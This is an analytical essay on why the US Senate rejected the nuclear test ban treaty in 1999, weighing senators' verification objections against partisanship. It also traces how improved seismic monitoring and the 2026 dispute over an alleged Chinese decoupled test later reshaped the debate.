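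The two sides disagreed about whether the Senate had hurried. In the Congressional Record (1999) for that day, the Democratic leader, Tom Daschle, said the Foreign Relations Committee had held 23 days of hearings on the INF Treaty and one on the test ban. Helms counted seven hearings in three committees and 22 scheduled hours of floor debate, compared with six hours for START II, a 1990s treaty cutting long-range weapons. Both counts can be right, because Daschle included only the Foreign Relations Committee. But most of the senators the treaty needed had committed themselves before the early October hearings ended.

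### Tests too small to detect

Clinton's officials applied a zero-yield standard, under which the treaty forbids any self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in a weapon test, however small. No seismic network can detect every such test, as the treaty's supporters admitted. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, said that the administration, the intelligence agencies and the Senate all agreed on this.

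Opponents added that a country could hide larger tests too. Rod Grams of Minnesota warned that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a salt dome, a technique called decoupling. He said it was commonly understood that the United States could not detect explosions below a few kilotons. On-site inspection did not reassure him, because 30 of the 51 countries on the treaty's executive council would have to approve each one, and the inspected country could close off 50 square kilometres. Pat Roberts of Kansas doubted that a country that had just cheated would let inspectors in. He also reminded the Senate that American intelligence had failed to foresee the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998.

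Some of the objections were about what the treaty banned rather than whether violations could be detected. Grassley pointed out that the treaty never defines a "test", and said that Russia did not interpret the ban as Clinton did. If he was right, a better seismometer might detect a tiny Russian explosion without settling whether it violated the treaty. Paul Nitze had made a similar complaint about SALT II's vague definitions.

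The treaty's defenders replied that the tests most likely to escape detection would be too small to matter. Defense Secretary William Cohen testified that the United States would detect testing on a scale that could undermine its nuclear deterrent. This was the "adequate" standard Harold Brown had used for SALT II. Kimball argued that an explosion below a few hundred tons gives designers too little information about how a two-stage thermonuclear weapon will perform. He thought the international network, national intelligence and civilian seismic stations could together monitor tests of one ton or even less.

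Kimball's figure and Grams's differ by a factor of more than a thousand. If Kimball was right, a cheater could hide only tests that would teach it little about advanced weapons, but if Grams was right, it could hide tests of several kilotons and learn a good deal. Neither man gave evidence for his number, and the exact thresholds were secret, so a senator without time to study the classified material had to decide whom to trust.

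Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger disputed the claim that small tests would stay unimportant. In a letter that Helms put into the record, he asked how supporters could be so sure when technology was changing so quickly. A week earlier, he and two other former officials had asked for a postponement, and he came out against the treaty only when that request failed.

Supporters also argued that the United States would need to watch for foreign nuclear tests whether or not it joined the treaty, and that the treaty would add monitoring stations in places the United States could not otherwise reach. Tim Johnson, a South Dakota Democrat, counted more than 30 in Russia, 11 in China and 17 in the Middle East. Opponents rarely answered this argument directly. A senator concerned only with catching other countries' tests should have found the added stations attractive. Opponents could still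 object that the treaty would stop the United States from testing while others cheated, but that objection concerned American restraint as well as monitoring.

Larry Craig, an Idaho Republican, used two standards of verification in the same speech. He said effective verification had always meant detecting a breach in time to respond and protect national security. Then he called the test ban impossible to verify because it covered explosions of any size. Under his own definition, he also needed to show that the undetectable tests were dangerous.

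### Ageing warheads

Besides verification, opponents' main objection was that American warheads deteriorate in unpredictable ways and that only nuclear tests could show whether they still worked. The government's alternative was the Stockpile Stewardship Program, a $4.5 billion-a-year effort to maintain warheads using computer simulation, laboratory experiments and inspection of parts. The program would not be complete for about another decade.

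Both sides could quote the directors of the three nuclear weapons laboratories. On 7 October the directors told the Armed Services Committee that the country was entering "uncharted waters" and that nobody could guarantee the programme's success. When the Michigan Democrat Carl Levin pressed them, they said they supported the treaty, provided that Congress fully funded the programme and the Senate adopted six safeguards. Under one safeguard, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer vouch for a critical type of warhead. The next day the directors wrote that they were confident of maintaining the deterrent without testing.

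Opponents did not think a president would use the right to withdraw. Roberts said that leaving the treaty would make pulling Excalibur from the stone look trivial. Kissinger also considered withdrawal more theoretical than practical, because reluctance to leave a treaty with so many members would be even greater than reluctance to leave one with a single partner.

Lott and Kyl also cited a 1987 study from the Livermore laboratory. It found that a third of the weapon designs introduced since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems, and that testing had uncovered most of those problems. Kimball answered with a 1996 study by all three laboratories, which found that nuclear tests had revealed fewer than 1 per cent of about 830 defects found in stockpiled weapons between 1958 and 1993. The two findings are compatible because the first counts designs and the second counts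 individual defects, so a few serious faults spread across several designs could produce both. The second study shows that inspection of parts found nearly all the defects, which supports the defenders' view of how to maintain an arsenal.

C. Paul Robinson, who directed the Sandia laboratory, warned that the United States would be at "an intolerable disadvantage" if it kept to zero yield while others tested up to the limit of detection. He also testified that explosions below a kiloton could be useful for some kinds of design. Anyone who believes that small tests are valuable has reason to oppose the ban, both because other countries could gain something important by cheating and because the United States would lose something important by complying.

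A senator who accepted Robinson's view could therefore sincerely complain about verification and still vote against a perfectly verified ban. Better monitoring would stop the Russians from gaining an advantage but would not let American designers resume testing. In the model used earlier, this senator has high values for both L, the loss from undetected cheating, and C, the cost of American restraint.

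### Proliferation and permanence

Opponents also doubted that the ban would stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan had tested in 1998, even though the United States had not tested for six years. Craig said that hostile governments might be satisfied with crude, untested bombs, as South Africa and Pakistan had been for years. Kissinger argued that countries seek nuclear weapons because of local rivalries and their own security needs, whatever the major powers do.

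This objection is in slight tension with the warnings about cheating, because a country that can build a usable bomb without testing gains less from a secret test. An opponent could answer that the danger of secret tests came mainly from Russia and China, which wanted to improve advanced weapons, and that North Korea or Iraq could ignore the ban. But then even detecting every test would have done little about North Korea, so better monitoring could not have met the objection.

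Nitze, who had helped lead the campaign against SALT II, supported the test ban. He thought failing to ratify it would weaken the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the nuclear powers had promised a test ban when they persuaded other countries to make that treaty permanent in 1995. His support makes it harder to dismiss his earlier criticism of SALT II as hostility to arms control in general.

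The permanence of the test ban troubled even some people who might have accepted a temporary one. Schlesinger criticised it in his testimony, and Kissinger said it compounded the verification problem. According to Grams, the Clinton administration first wanted a ten-year treaty that allowed very small tests, and he thought the Senate might well have approved that. Thomas Graham, a former US arms control negotiator, doubted that other countries would have agreed. At a press conference the day after the vote, recorded in the Arms Control Association's *Damage Assessment*, he called a treaty allowing small tests "totally non-negotiable". Countries without nuclear weapons had also responded to the ten-year proposal by suggesting that their own promise not to acquire them last only ten years.

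A treaty that allowed small tests would not have clearly shown whether the verification objections were sincere, either. It would have removed the hardest verification problem, detecting tiny explosions, but it would also have let American laboratories keep testing. A senator worried about Russian cheating and a senator who wanted American tests could both have voted for it.

### What the leading opponents said

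On the last day, eight Republicans explained their opposition in speeches or written statements that complained about both verification and the reliability of American warheads. They were Helms, Grams, Grassley, Roberts, Craig, James Inhofe of Oklahoma, Slade Gorton of Washington and Mike DeWine of Ohio. Roberts and Grassley put verification first. Craig, DeWine and Inhofe emphasized the warheads more, and Inhofe mentioned verification only in passing.

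The next table covers the five senators who did most to shape the debate or whose votes mattered most to its outcome.

| Senator | Place of verification in his stated case | Other objections or concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Jesse Helms | Named first, alongside the safety and reliability of warheads | A permanent ban at zero yield; Clinton's record on proliferation |
| Jon Kyl | One of several reasons | Damage to the US deterrent; no benefit for non-proliferation; weak enforcement |
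| Trent Lott | Named first the day after the vote | The need for tests to find faults in warheads |
| Richard Lugar | One of several reasons | Weak enforcement; limits on modernising US weapons |
| John Warner | No clear ranking | Doubt that this treaty clearly served the national interest; a preference for delay |

In these statements, none of the five promised to support the treaty if its verification improved. Nor did any of them say the monitoring was satisfactory but oppose the treaty anyway, as Barry Goldwater had done with SALT II.

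Helms and Kyl left strong evidence that monitoring would not have decided their votes. Helms wanted the Senate to defeat the treaty so that the next president could set his own nuclear testing policy. He did say that Clinton would have negotiated a treaty that could pass if he had asked for the Senate's advice. But in 1988 Helms had voted against the INF Treaty, which came from a Republican president and had the most intrusive inspections Moscow had ever accepted.

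Kyl put into the record a 1992 statement by President Bush and drew attention to the passage saying that the United States must continue a few underground tests "regardless of the actions of other countries". His immediate purpose was to correct a Democrat who had said that Bush supported a moratorium. But anyone who agrees with Bush's statement has to reject a complete ban, even if the United States can prove that every other country is complying. Kyl, like Helms, was probably an unconditional opponent, whom no improvement in verification would have won over.

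Other senators left more room for persuasion. Grassley had voted for a nine-month moratorium in 1992, and he hoped technology would "one day rise to the level of verifying" a zero-yield ban. Grams could imagine ratifying a better treaty once verification and enforcement had improved and the laboratories had the equipment they needed to maintain warheads. Gorton thought time and new technology might make ratification advisable. These statements were easy to make because none of the three had to name a date or a detection threshold. Grassley came closest of the three to being a conditional opponent, though he too had doubts about the warheads.

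Senators on both sides accepted roughly the same facts about detecting very small explosions. They disagreed about how much an undetected test would matter and what the United States would gain or lose by giving up its own tests. James Jeffords, a Vermont Republican, agreed with opponents that the treaty's verification was not airtight but voted for the treaty. Herb Kohl, a Wisconsin Democrat, also voted for it, though he admitted that the smallest tests would escape detection.

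### Clinton's enemies and the Democrats' gamble

The House had impeached Clinton in December 1998 over his testimony about Monica Lewinsky, a former White House intern, and the Senate had acquitted him eight months before the treaty vote. John Isaacs, an arms control campaigner with 27 years' experience of Congress, thought Republicans despised the president enough to harm national security in order to hurt him. He described the debate as at least "three parts politics for every one part substance". He also said Helms had taunted Clinton about Lewinsky just before the vote.

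Isaacs's own side had lost the day before, and he said he hoped to use some Republicans' votes against them at the next election. But there is other evidence of partisanship. Bob Smith, a New Hampshire conservative, objected to a postponement because it would let the White House claim victory, and he told the Senate there was "no conservative victory in that".

Isaacs also thought the treaty could easily pass if George W. Bush became president and wanted it. Some history supports this view. Bunn and Rhinelander knew of only one important security treaty negotiated under a Democratic president that the Senate had approved since the 1940s without a Republican president's help, the partial test ban of 1963. This suggests that the president's party mattered, although there were few such treaties and they differed in many other ways.

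A new office could also move a Republican toward supporting a test ban. Cohen had opposed a comprehensive ban as a Republican senator, but he defended this one as Clinton's defense secretary. His new job may have given him better information as well as a new loyalty, so his change of position doesn't show that either view was insincere.

The Democrats' tactical choices contributed to the defeat. They had demanded a vote for so long that they would have looked foolish refusing one. Joseph Biden said the choice was like one between dying with nobody knowing who shot you and dying with the world at least knowing who did it. Some Democrats also thought a defeat would give them a useful issue in the 2000 election, since polls showed that large majorities favoured the treaty. Isaacs admitted that his side had misjudged how quickly Republicans would unite and had expected to win over Lugar, Warner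 and the New Mexico Republican Pete Domenici.

The White House had done little to win those three. Lubell, who directed public affairs for the American Physical Society, complained that it had avoided courting them for more than two years and that hatred of Clinton had become a mantra for conservative Republicans. Both complaints may be true. A president with many enemies in the other party had a greater need than most presidents for the support of its moderates, but Clinton began his serious campaign for the treaty only in the week before the vote was due.

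### Sixty-two senators ask for a delay

On 12 October, 62 senators signed a letter asking to put off the treaty until the next Congress. Warner and Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a New York Democrat, had circulated it. Bunn and Rhinelander count 24 Republicans among the signers, which leaves 38 Democrats. An Arms Control Association commentary mentions 17 Republicans siding with the Democrats on a delay, perhaps because its author assumed all 45 Democrats had signed.

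A postponement required the consent of all 100 senators. Lott wanted Clinton to request a postponement in writing and to promise not to bring the treaty back during his presidency. Clinton made the request but would not make the promise. Daschle then pledged not to seek a vote before 2001 except in extraordinary circumstances, and he and Lott reached a tentative agreement. Helms, Kyl, Inhofe, Smith and Paul Coverdell of Georgia told Lott they would block it.

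The 24 Republican signers had another way to avoid a vote on the treaty. The Senate had turned to other business, and Lott needed a simple majority to return to the treaty. If five of the signers had joined the Democrats, the vote would have been 50 to 50 and his motion would have failed. Instead it passed 55 to 45, which led to the treaty's defeat. Every Republican supported the motion, including the four who later voted for the treaty. Warner explained that Republicans should never have to challenge their leader in this way.

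Party loyalty clearly decided the vote on the motion. Its effect on the treaty vote an hour or two later is less clear, because four Republicans who had just voted with Lott then broke with most of their party. The other Republicans may have sincerely opposed the treaty but regretted having to reject it in public.

The letter is good evidence against the claim that Republicans as a group wanted to humiliate Clinton, since twenty-four of them asked to spare him a defeat. But it is little evidence about verification. According to Kimball, the treaty's monitoring network was due for completion in 2001, so a delay might have brought better monitoring, but senators gave other reasons for wanting a delay. Some signers wanted more time to study the treaty, and others opposed it but feared the diplomatic damage of rejecting it. Gorton wanted to wait so that a new president could make the case, which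 is consistent with disliking Clinton but also with thinking he had handled the treaty badly.

George Bunn, who had helped negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and John Rhinelander estimated that only "a dozen or so" Republican senators were irreconcilably opposed to treaty limits on American weapons. They did not list the senators or explain how they reached the number. If they were right, about 38 of the Republicans who voted no could in principle have been persuaded. The test ban needed 18 of them, assuming that Robert Byrd, the West Virginia Democrat who voted "present", would have voted yes.

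Better seismometers alone would not have won over all of those 38. Some might have wanted more confidence in the warheads, and others a Republican president or a treaty with an expiry date. Bunn and Rhinelander's dozen includes only the senators who would have rejected almost any limit. The number who would have rejected this treaty even with perfect verification was probably a good deal larger.

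### Merits or misinformation

Owens (1999), a conservative who had handled relations with Congress for the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programmes in the 1980s, argued in *The Senate Rejects Junk Arms Control* that the treaty deserved to fail on its merits. He gave four reasons for the opponents' votes: the ban would not stop proliferation or testing, would limit American options in an uncertain future, would weaken the arsenal, and could not be verified or enforced. Although he defended the senators' sincerity, he listed verification last and did not present it as their main objection.

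Perfect detection would not have answered two of his arguments. He compared the test ban with the 1972 treaty on missile defences, which still restricted the United States 27 years later even though the Soviet Union no longer existed. He also argued that governments are tempted to explain away the violations they detect, because responding would endanger further talks.

Kimball blamed the treaty's defeat on a small group of determined opponents, the distrust between Clinton and Congress, and the president's failure to campaign earlier. He thought that many senators voted no because they believed false or misleading claims about the need for testing and had no time to check them. This implies that many of those senators were sincere, since someone using verification as a pretext would not need to be misled about it.

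Kimball's account explains the timing better than Owens's. If the treaty was plainly bad on its merits, its opponents had less reason to fear long hearings and negotiation over conditions. Owens better explains why senators who were not very hostile to arms control or to Clinton voted no. He named Lugar, Domenici, Olympia Snowe of Maine and Thad Cochran of Mississippi, and mocked the idea that they were right-wing extremists.

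### Richard Lugar

Lugar is the hardest of these senators to fit into a partisan explanation. He was an Indiana Republican who had long supported arms control agreements, and he had backed the Chemical Weapons Convention when Clinton sought its approval in 1997. On the floor he criticized how his party's leaders were handling the test ban, calling the process abrupt, truncated and "highly politicized", and admitted that many senators knew little about the treaty. He also signed the letter asking for a delay. A senator who only wanted to help his party defeat Clinton would be unlikely to have given the Democrats their best complaint about the procedure.

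He did vote for Lott's motion to return to the treaty, as every Republican did, so he was not immune to party pressure. Clinton's impeachment had also come between the two treaties. But the reasons he gave for his vote were about the test ban itself. He considered it unverifiable and believed it would prevent the United States from modernising its weapons and making them safer. He also thought it fell below the standard of arms control treaties the Senate had already approved.

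Gorton, who endorsed Lugar's speech, considered enforcement Lugar's most important objection. Lugar said the treaty "simply has no teeth" because the only response to an illegal test was possible sanctions. Countries that wanted nuclear weapons badly enough would accept that risk. A better monitoring network could have given the United States firmer proof of a violation and perhaps made it easier to get 30 countries to approve an inspection, but it could not have made those countries impose a penalty that would deter a determined government.

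Lugar was very probably sincere about verification, but he also stated other objections, so better monitoring alone is unlikely to have won his vote. Several months of hearings and negotiated conditions might have. Graham thought extensive hearings in three committees would have given the treaty a chance. The agreement of 1 October ruled out such hearings, so Lugar never had to say which conditions would have been enough.

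## Did better test monitoring after 1999 win over opponents?

When the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999, much of the treaty's monitoring network had not been built. Over the next dozen years engineers built most of the stations, while the text of the treaty stayed the same. Senators who had voted no only because they doubted the monitoring therefore had a reason to change their minds. Comparing opposition before and after doesn't isolate the effect of monitoring, because American laboratories also became more confident that they could maintain warheads without testing, which weakened the opponents' other main objection.

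### From a plan to a working network

The treaty's International Monitoring System has 170 seismic stations that record vibrations from underground explosions, 11 hydroacoustic stations that detect underwater ones, 60 infrasound stations that pick up very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 radionuclide stations that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Only 29 of the 80 radionuclide stations were operating in January 2002, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). By 2013, 280 of the 321 sites had sensors, Pierce Corden reported in a review of the treaty's prospects.

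Some of the technology was also new. Radioactive forms of xenon, an unreactive gas, can seep out of the ground for days or weeks after an underground nuclear test, and detecting them helps show that the explosion was nuclear. When trials began around 1999, only one prototype detector was suitable for the network. By February 2011, 26 stations were sending xenon data to the treaty organisation in Vienna, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012).

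Seismologists made their largest gains by using regional waves, which travel through the Earth's crust for up to about 1,600 kilometres. Earlier monitoring had relied on waves that travel through the deep Earth to stations thousands of kilometres away, but these are often too weak to identify an explosion below a kiloton. Regional waves are stronger but vary with the local rock, so analysts had to calibrate their methods for each region. When archives of regional recordings from Central Asia opened after the Soviet collapse, seismologists found 26 Soviet nuclear explosions at one test site that they had missed, most of them below a kiloton.

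In *Verification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*, Van der Vink (2010) estimated that the ability to detect a secret test had improved about tenfold in ten years. He was writing for the Ploughshares Fund, which supports arms control, but the National Research Council also found that monitoring had become better than experts had predicted in 1999.

The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, according to Rob Floyd, the head of the treaty organisation, quoted in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026). But North Korea announced these tests, so they show that the network can detect a country that tests openly, which is easier than catching one that tries to hide.

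### How a cavity muffles a bomb

The most plausible way to hide a test is decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Scientists first proposed it in 1959, and the United States presented it to British and Soviet negotiators in the test ban talks. Krass's account of the weapons laboratories suggests that the inventors may have hoped to show that nobody could verify a ban. The method does work, at least for small explosions.

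In an ordinary underground test, the explosion melts and crushes the rock packed around the bomb and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb explodes in a large enough cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside, and the walls flex without breaking. This can reduce the seismic signal by a factor of up to 70.

For a small explosion in hard rock, in a region that carries seismic waves well, analysts estimate the magnitude from the yield Y, in kilotons, as

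$$m_b = 4.45 + \log Y$$

An ordinary 1-kiloton test therefore registers a magnitude of about 4.45. Muffling it by a factor of 70 subtracts log 70, or about 1.85, and leaves 2.6. The explosion would look like an ordinary test of 14 tons.

But the National Academy of Sciences pointed out that only one nuclear test had ever reduced its signal by a factor of 70. In 1966 the United States set off a 0.38-kiloton device in a salt cavity left by a much larger nuclear explosion. The Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity in 1976, but the cavity was too small for the bomb. The signal fell by a factor of only about 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it. Experiments with chemical explosives have typically achieved factors of 10 to 30.

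Decoupling a larger bomb is also difficult. Fully muffling a 1-kiloton explosion in salt a kilometre underground requires a spherical cavity about 25 metres in radius, and the volume must grow in proportion to the yield. The tester has to dispose of the excavated material in secret, keep high-pressure radioactive gas from escaping, and make sure that the bomb is no more powerful than planned. No country had practical experience decoupling a nuclear explosion in hard rock, which is far more common than thick salt.

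### What the two committees found

After the 1999 defeat, the Clinton administration asked John Shalikashvili, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review the treaty. He asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the technical questions. The Obama administration later asked for an update, which the National Research Council, the academy's operating arm, published in 2012. The next table compares the two committees' findings about underground tests.

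| Type of underground test | 2002 committee | 2012 committee |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt to hide it, in Europe, Asia or North Africa | Detectable down to about 0.1 kilotons | 90% chance of detection at 0.09 to 0.22 kilotons |
| No attempt to hide it, anywhere in the world | Detectable at 1 kiloton or more | 90% chance of detection at 0.22 to 0.56 kilotons |
| Muffled in a cavity | Nobody could confidently hide more than 1 or 2 kilotons | Must stay below 1 kiloton in most northern regions to have a 90% chance of escaping |

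The 2012 column gives ranges because rock in some regions carries seismic waves better than in others. The two figures in the first row differ little, but the 2002 figure was a forecast of how the finished network would perform, while the 2012 figure came largely from experience with 38 working stations of the 50 planned for the primary seismic network. By 2012, a senator who had distrusted such forecasts in 1999 could look at actual results.

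Experts supported the forecast even then. In September 1999, a month before the vote, the American Geophysical Union and the Seismological Society of America said they were confident that the world's combined monitoring resources would meet the treaty's verification goals.

A government planning to cheat would also need a bigger margin of safety than these thresholds suggest. In a region that carries seismic waves well, an unmuffled 90-ton test would have only a 10 per cent chance of escaping detection by the primary seismic stations. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would mean cutting the yield to about 35 tons. Countries have usually needed many tests to develop a new weapon, and each one adds to the risk. The National Research Council calculated that a country with a 90 per cent chance of hiding one test has an 81 per cent chance of hiding two and a 73 per cent chance of hiding three.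 By the same arithmetic, its chance of hiding ten is only 35 per cent.

These findings did not answer every objection. The committee accepted that Russia and China were the countries most capable of hiding tests, and that an experienced nuclear power could use small secret tests to check its computer models and modernise its arsenal. But it judged that either country would probably need several tests of more than a kiloton to deploy a new type of strategic weapon beyond its past experience. Such tests would probably be detectable even if the country tried to hide them.

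The National Research Council also found that the Stockpile Stewardship Program had been more successful than expected in 1999. It thought the United States could maintain its warheads indefinitely without testing, given enough money and political support. Anyone who began supporting the treaty after 2002 could therefore have been persuaded by better monitoring, more confidence in the warheads, or both.

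### Kissinger, Shultz and two senators

Henry Kissinger was the most prominent opponent to change position. In January 2007 he joined George Shultz, William Perry and Sam Nunn in a *Wall Street Journal* article that called for a bipartisan effort to ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), with "periodic review" of the treaty and "taking advantage of recent technical advances". The Arms Control Association's *Former Secretary of State Shultz Reiterates Support for CTBT* quotes the proposal.

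In 1999 Kissinger had objected that the ban was permanent and that this made the verification problem worse. Periodic review therefore addressed one of his complaints, and better monitoring may have addressed another. His opposition seems to have depended on more than one condition. However, the article had four authors, so its wording may not reflect what mattered most to him.

Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, tied the case for ratification more directly to new evidence. In Rome in April 2009 he said that Republicans "might have been right" to vote against the treaty some years earlier but would be right to vote for it now, "based on these new facts". At a later event on Capitol Hill he said that a network now existed that could detect "all, even small tests". He was exaggerating, since neither committee had claimed that the network could detect every test. The Arms Control Association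 reports that he also cited the success of the stewardship programme and saw no need for new weapons.

Shultz never had to vote on the treaty, and he was describing how a reasonable senator might change position. He gave Republicans a way to support the treaty without admitting they had been wrong in 1999. But to show that better monitoring won votes, we would need senators who accepted his argument, and there is little evidence that any did.

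John McCain of Arizona and Richard Lugar had both voted against the treaty in 1999, and both had doubted that the monitoring system could detect small tests. In July 2009 McCain said he would consider supporting the treaty if the Senate addressed his concerns, while Lugar was undecided. According to the Taipei Times' *Foes of nuclear test ban waver* (2009), McCain reasoned that a carefully implemented ban would be a step towards a world without nuclear weapons, a goal he shared with Obama. Neither senator gave better monitoring as a reason to reconsider.

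McCain's openness is still some evidence that Republicans would not automatically reject a Democratic president's treaty. Lugar was gathering Republican votes for a new treaty with Russia on long-range weapons, and he wanted to delay the test ban so that an argument over it would not hurt that treaty. He was therefore willing to help a Democratic president pass an arms treaty, as he had been in 1997, but he did not commit to supporting the test ban.

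### Jon Kyl and the need to test

Jon Kyl, who had organised the opposition in 1999, did not change his position. In October 2009 he published "Why We Need to Test Nuclear Weapons" in the *Wall Street Journal*. The Arms Control Association replied that advances in monitoring and warhead maintenance should have answered the concerns of many senators who voted no, and accused Kyl of repeating old and misleading arguments.

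Kyl's title indicates that he believed the United States needed to test, which fits the statement in favour of further tests that he had quoted in 1999. If he did believe this, no monitoring network could have won his vote, though he may also have had sincere doubts about monitoring.

Other opponents still had objections unrelated to cheating. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* summarises their argument that many small modifications gradually make a warhead different from the version tested, so only new tests can restore confidence in it. They also argued that new threats require new weapons, which the United States would have to test. By then, officials had completed 12 annual assessments and found the existing warheads safe and reliable, but those findings could not satisfy anyone who wanted new ones.

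### The missing second vote

Supporters expected better technology to help them win ratification. The Arms Control Association's *Learning From the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* claimed that the prospects for ratification had never been better, because technical progress had strengthened the case for the treaty and the political balance in the Senate had changed. President George W. Bush had continued the moratorium on testing but had not asked the Senate to reconsider the treaty. Obama promised to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but the Senate never voted on the treaty again.

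Obama would have needed at least seven Republicans in 2009 even if every Democrat and allied independent had supported him. His officials would probably have asked for a vote if they had been sure of seven, so the lack of a vote suggests that better monitoring had not persuaded enough senators. It doesn't show whether he had three or four of the seven, or none. He also had other business before the Senate, including the treaty with Russia.

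The same uncertainty applies to individual senators. A senator persuaded by the National Academies' findings had little reason to say so before a vote, because he would have angered his party and gained nothing. The remedy test works only if senators respond to the remedy, and most of those who voted no in 1999 never had to explain why the improvements were insufficient.

### Did opponents move the goalposts?

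Corden, who supported ratification, complained that critics kept raising the standard for effective verification. As instruments improved, Corden said, they demanded detection of smaller and smaller explosions and argued that these were more dangerous than anyone had thought. If Corden was right, no improvement in monitoring would have satisfied these critics.

Opponents can reply that the treaty itself set the standard monitoring has to meet. Clinton's own zero-yield rule covered even the smallest nuclear explosions, so a network that can detect a 100-ton explosion but not a 1-ton one has never been able to verify full compliance.

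Hydronuclear tests are the hardest to detect. They produce a chain reaction that releases less energy than the chemical explosive that sets it off. A country can carry one out inside a sealed steel vessel underground. The 2012 committee considered such tests "essentially impossible to detect" from a distance, and thought that even persistent monitoring nearby might not distinguish them from experiments that the treaty allows.

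Governments have also disagreed about whether explosions this small count as tests. During a moratorium from 1958 to 1961, American laboratories carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments to resolve safety problems in warheads. President Eisenhower decided that these were not nuclear weapon tests, because none released more energy than a pound of explosive. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian atomic energy minister, classified anything below a ton as a laboratory experiment. The US State Department said in 2011 that all the major nuclear powers understood the test ban to mean zero yield. But the treaty does not define an explosion. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, said in NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) that Russia and China may think it permits small chain reactions.

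Whether an opponent's standard changed therefore depends on what they asked for in 1999. Chuck Grassley had hoped that technology would one day be able to verify a zero-yield ban. Technology still could not do that in 2012, so he could have voted no again without changing his standard. The two committees largely answered Rod Grams's warnings about muffled tests and explosions of up to a few kilotons. If Grams had then objected over explosions of a few pounds, Corden's complaint would have been fair.

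Larry Craig's 1999 speech contained two standards for verification, so it could support either position. The later improvements mattered a great deal if verification only had to reveal dangerous cheating in time, but they could never be enough if it had to reveal explosions of any size.

In the model used earlier, better monitoring raises d, the chance of detection, for tests above a certain size. For the smallest tests, d stays close to zero, so the result depends on L, the loss from cheating that goes undetected. The 2012 committee found no significant advantage for a country that tested below a ton, although it thought such tests might help Russia maintain its existing weapons. The gap in detection would therefore matter only to an opponent who believed that very small tests were valuable.

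### The accusations against Russia and China

In 2019 the United States accused Russia of resuming nuclear tests. TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* says that Washington gave no proof and that Moscow denied the charge. TASS is a Russian state agency, so its account is not neutral. The article also says that the treaty organisation confirmed Russia's compliance. However, the organisation's network could not have ruled out a hydronuclear test.

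Russia withdrew its ratification of the treaty in 2023. In October 2025 President Donald Trump called for the United States to resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and used decoupling to hide them. China denied this and accused the United States of inventing an excuse to resume testing.

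Floyd said the monitoring system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test on that date and that later analysis had not changed this conclusion. He said the system can detect explosions of about 500 tons and above, which is more cautious than the 2012 committee's figures for Asia but close to its worst case for the whole world. Lewis also checked public seismic data for the day and found no sign of an explosion near the Chinese test site.

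Eleven days after DiNanno's speech, his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan in the treaty's network had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor near the site. Yeaw thought it was almost certainly a single explosion, because it resembled neither an earthquake nor the series of blasts typical of mining. Vesti.bg's *САЩ разкриват нови подробности за предполагаем таен китайски ядрен тест*, a Bulgarian account that draws on Newsweek, also mentions a Center for Strategic and International Studies study of satellite images that neither confirmed nor refuted the charge.

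By the formula above, a magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to about 20 tons if the explosive was in close contact with rock. If a cavity reduced the signal by a factor of 10 to 30, the yield would have been 200 to 600 tons, which fits what DiNanno said about China's preparations. But a single buried charge of about 20 tons of chemical explosive would produce a similar signal. Seismologists usually need recordings from at least three stations to locate an event well, and a seismometer alone cannot show that a small explosion was nuclear.

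Better monitoring helped create this dispute. Planners originally wanted the network to detect explosions of about a kiloton, or roughly magnitude 4. A network that did no better would have missed the tremor. O'Neill predicted this effect in 1991, arguing that sharper monitoring would give governments smaller things to complain about.

On-site inspections might have settled the question. The 2012 committee thought that an inspection would be very likely to find evidence of a test above about 100 tons if analysts could locate the test precisely and the host country did not obstruct the inspectors. But no country can request an inspection until the treaty enters into force, which requires ratification by 44 named states, including the United States and China. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) put total ratifications at 179 in September, but several of the 44 states had still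 not ratified.

Yeaw drew a different lesson. According to TASS, he called the treaty "basically a fig leaf" because it could not catch "ultra low yield tests". He also said the United States would suffer an intolerable disadvantage if it kept strictly to zero yield while rivals could test undetected. C. Paul Robinson of the Sandia laboratory had made almost the same argument in 1999. Yeaw used China's alleged preparations for tests with yields of hundreds of tons as the starting point for what an "equal basis" might mean, and left the decision to Trump.

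His complaint combines two problems. Better instruments could help expose a muffled, or "decoupled", test of several hundred tons, but they are unlikely to expose a hydronuclear test in a steel vessel. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment with conventional explosives that should help the United States recognise decoupled tests, the kind of research the 2012 committee had recommended. The work suggests that American officials take the detection problem seriously, but they would want to know about Chinese tests with or without a treaty.

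If the research succeeds and confirms the charge against China, it could make ratification less likely. Senators who feared undetected cheating would have better instruments, but they would also have proof that China had cheated. Those who wanted the United States to test again would have a stronger argument than they had in 1999.

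## Did senators apply the same verification standard to every treaty?

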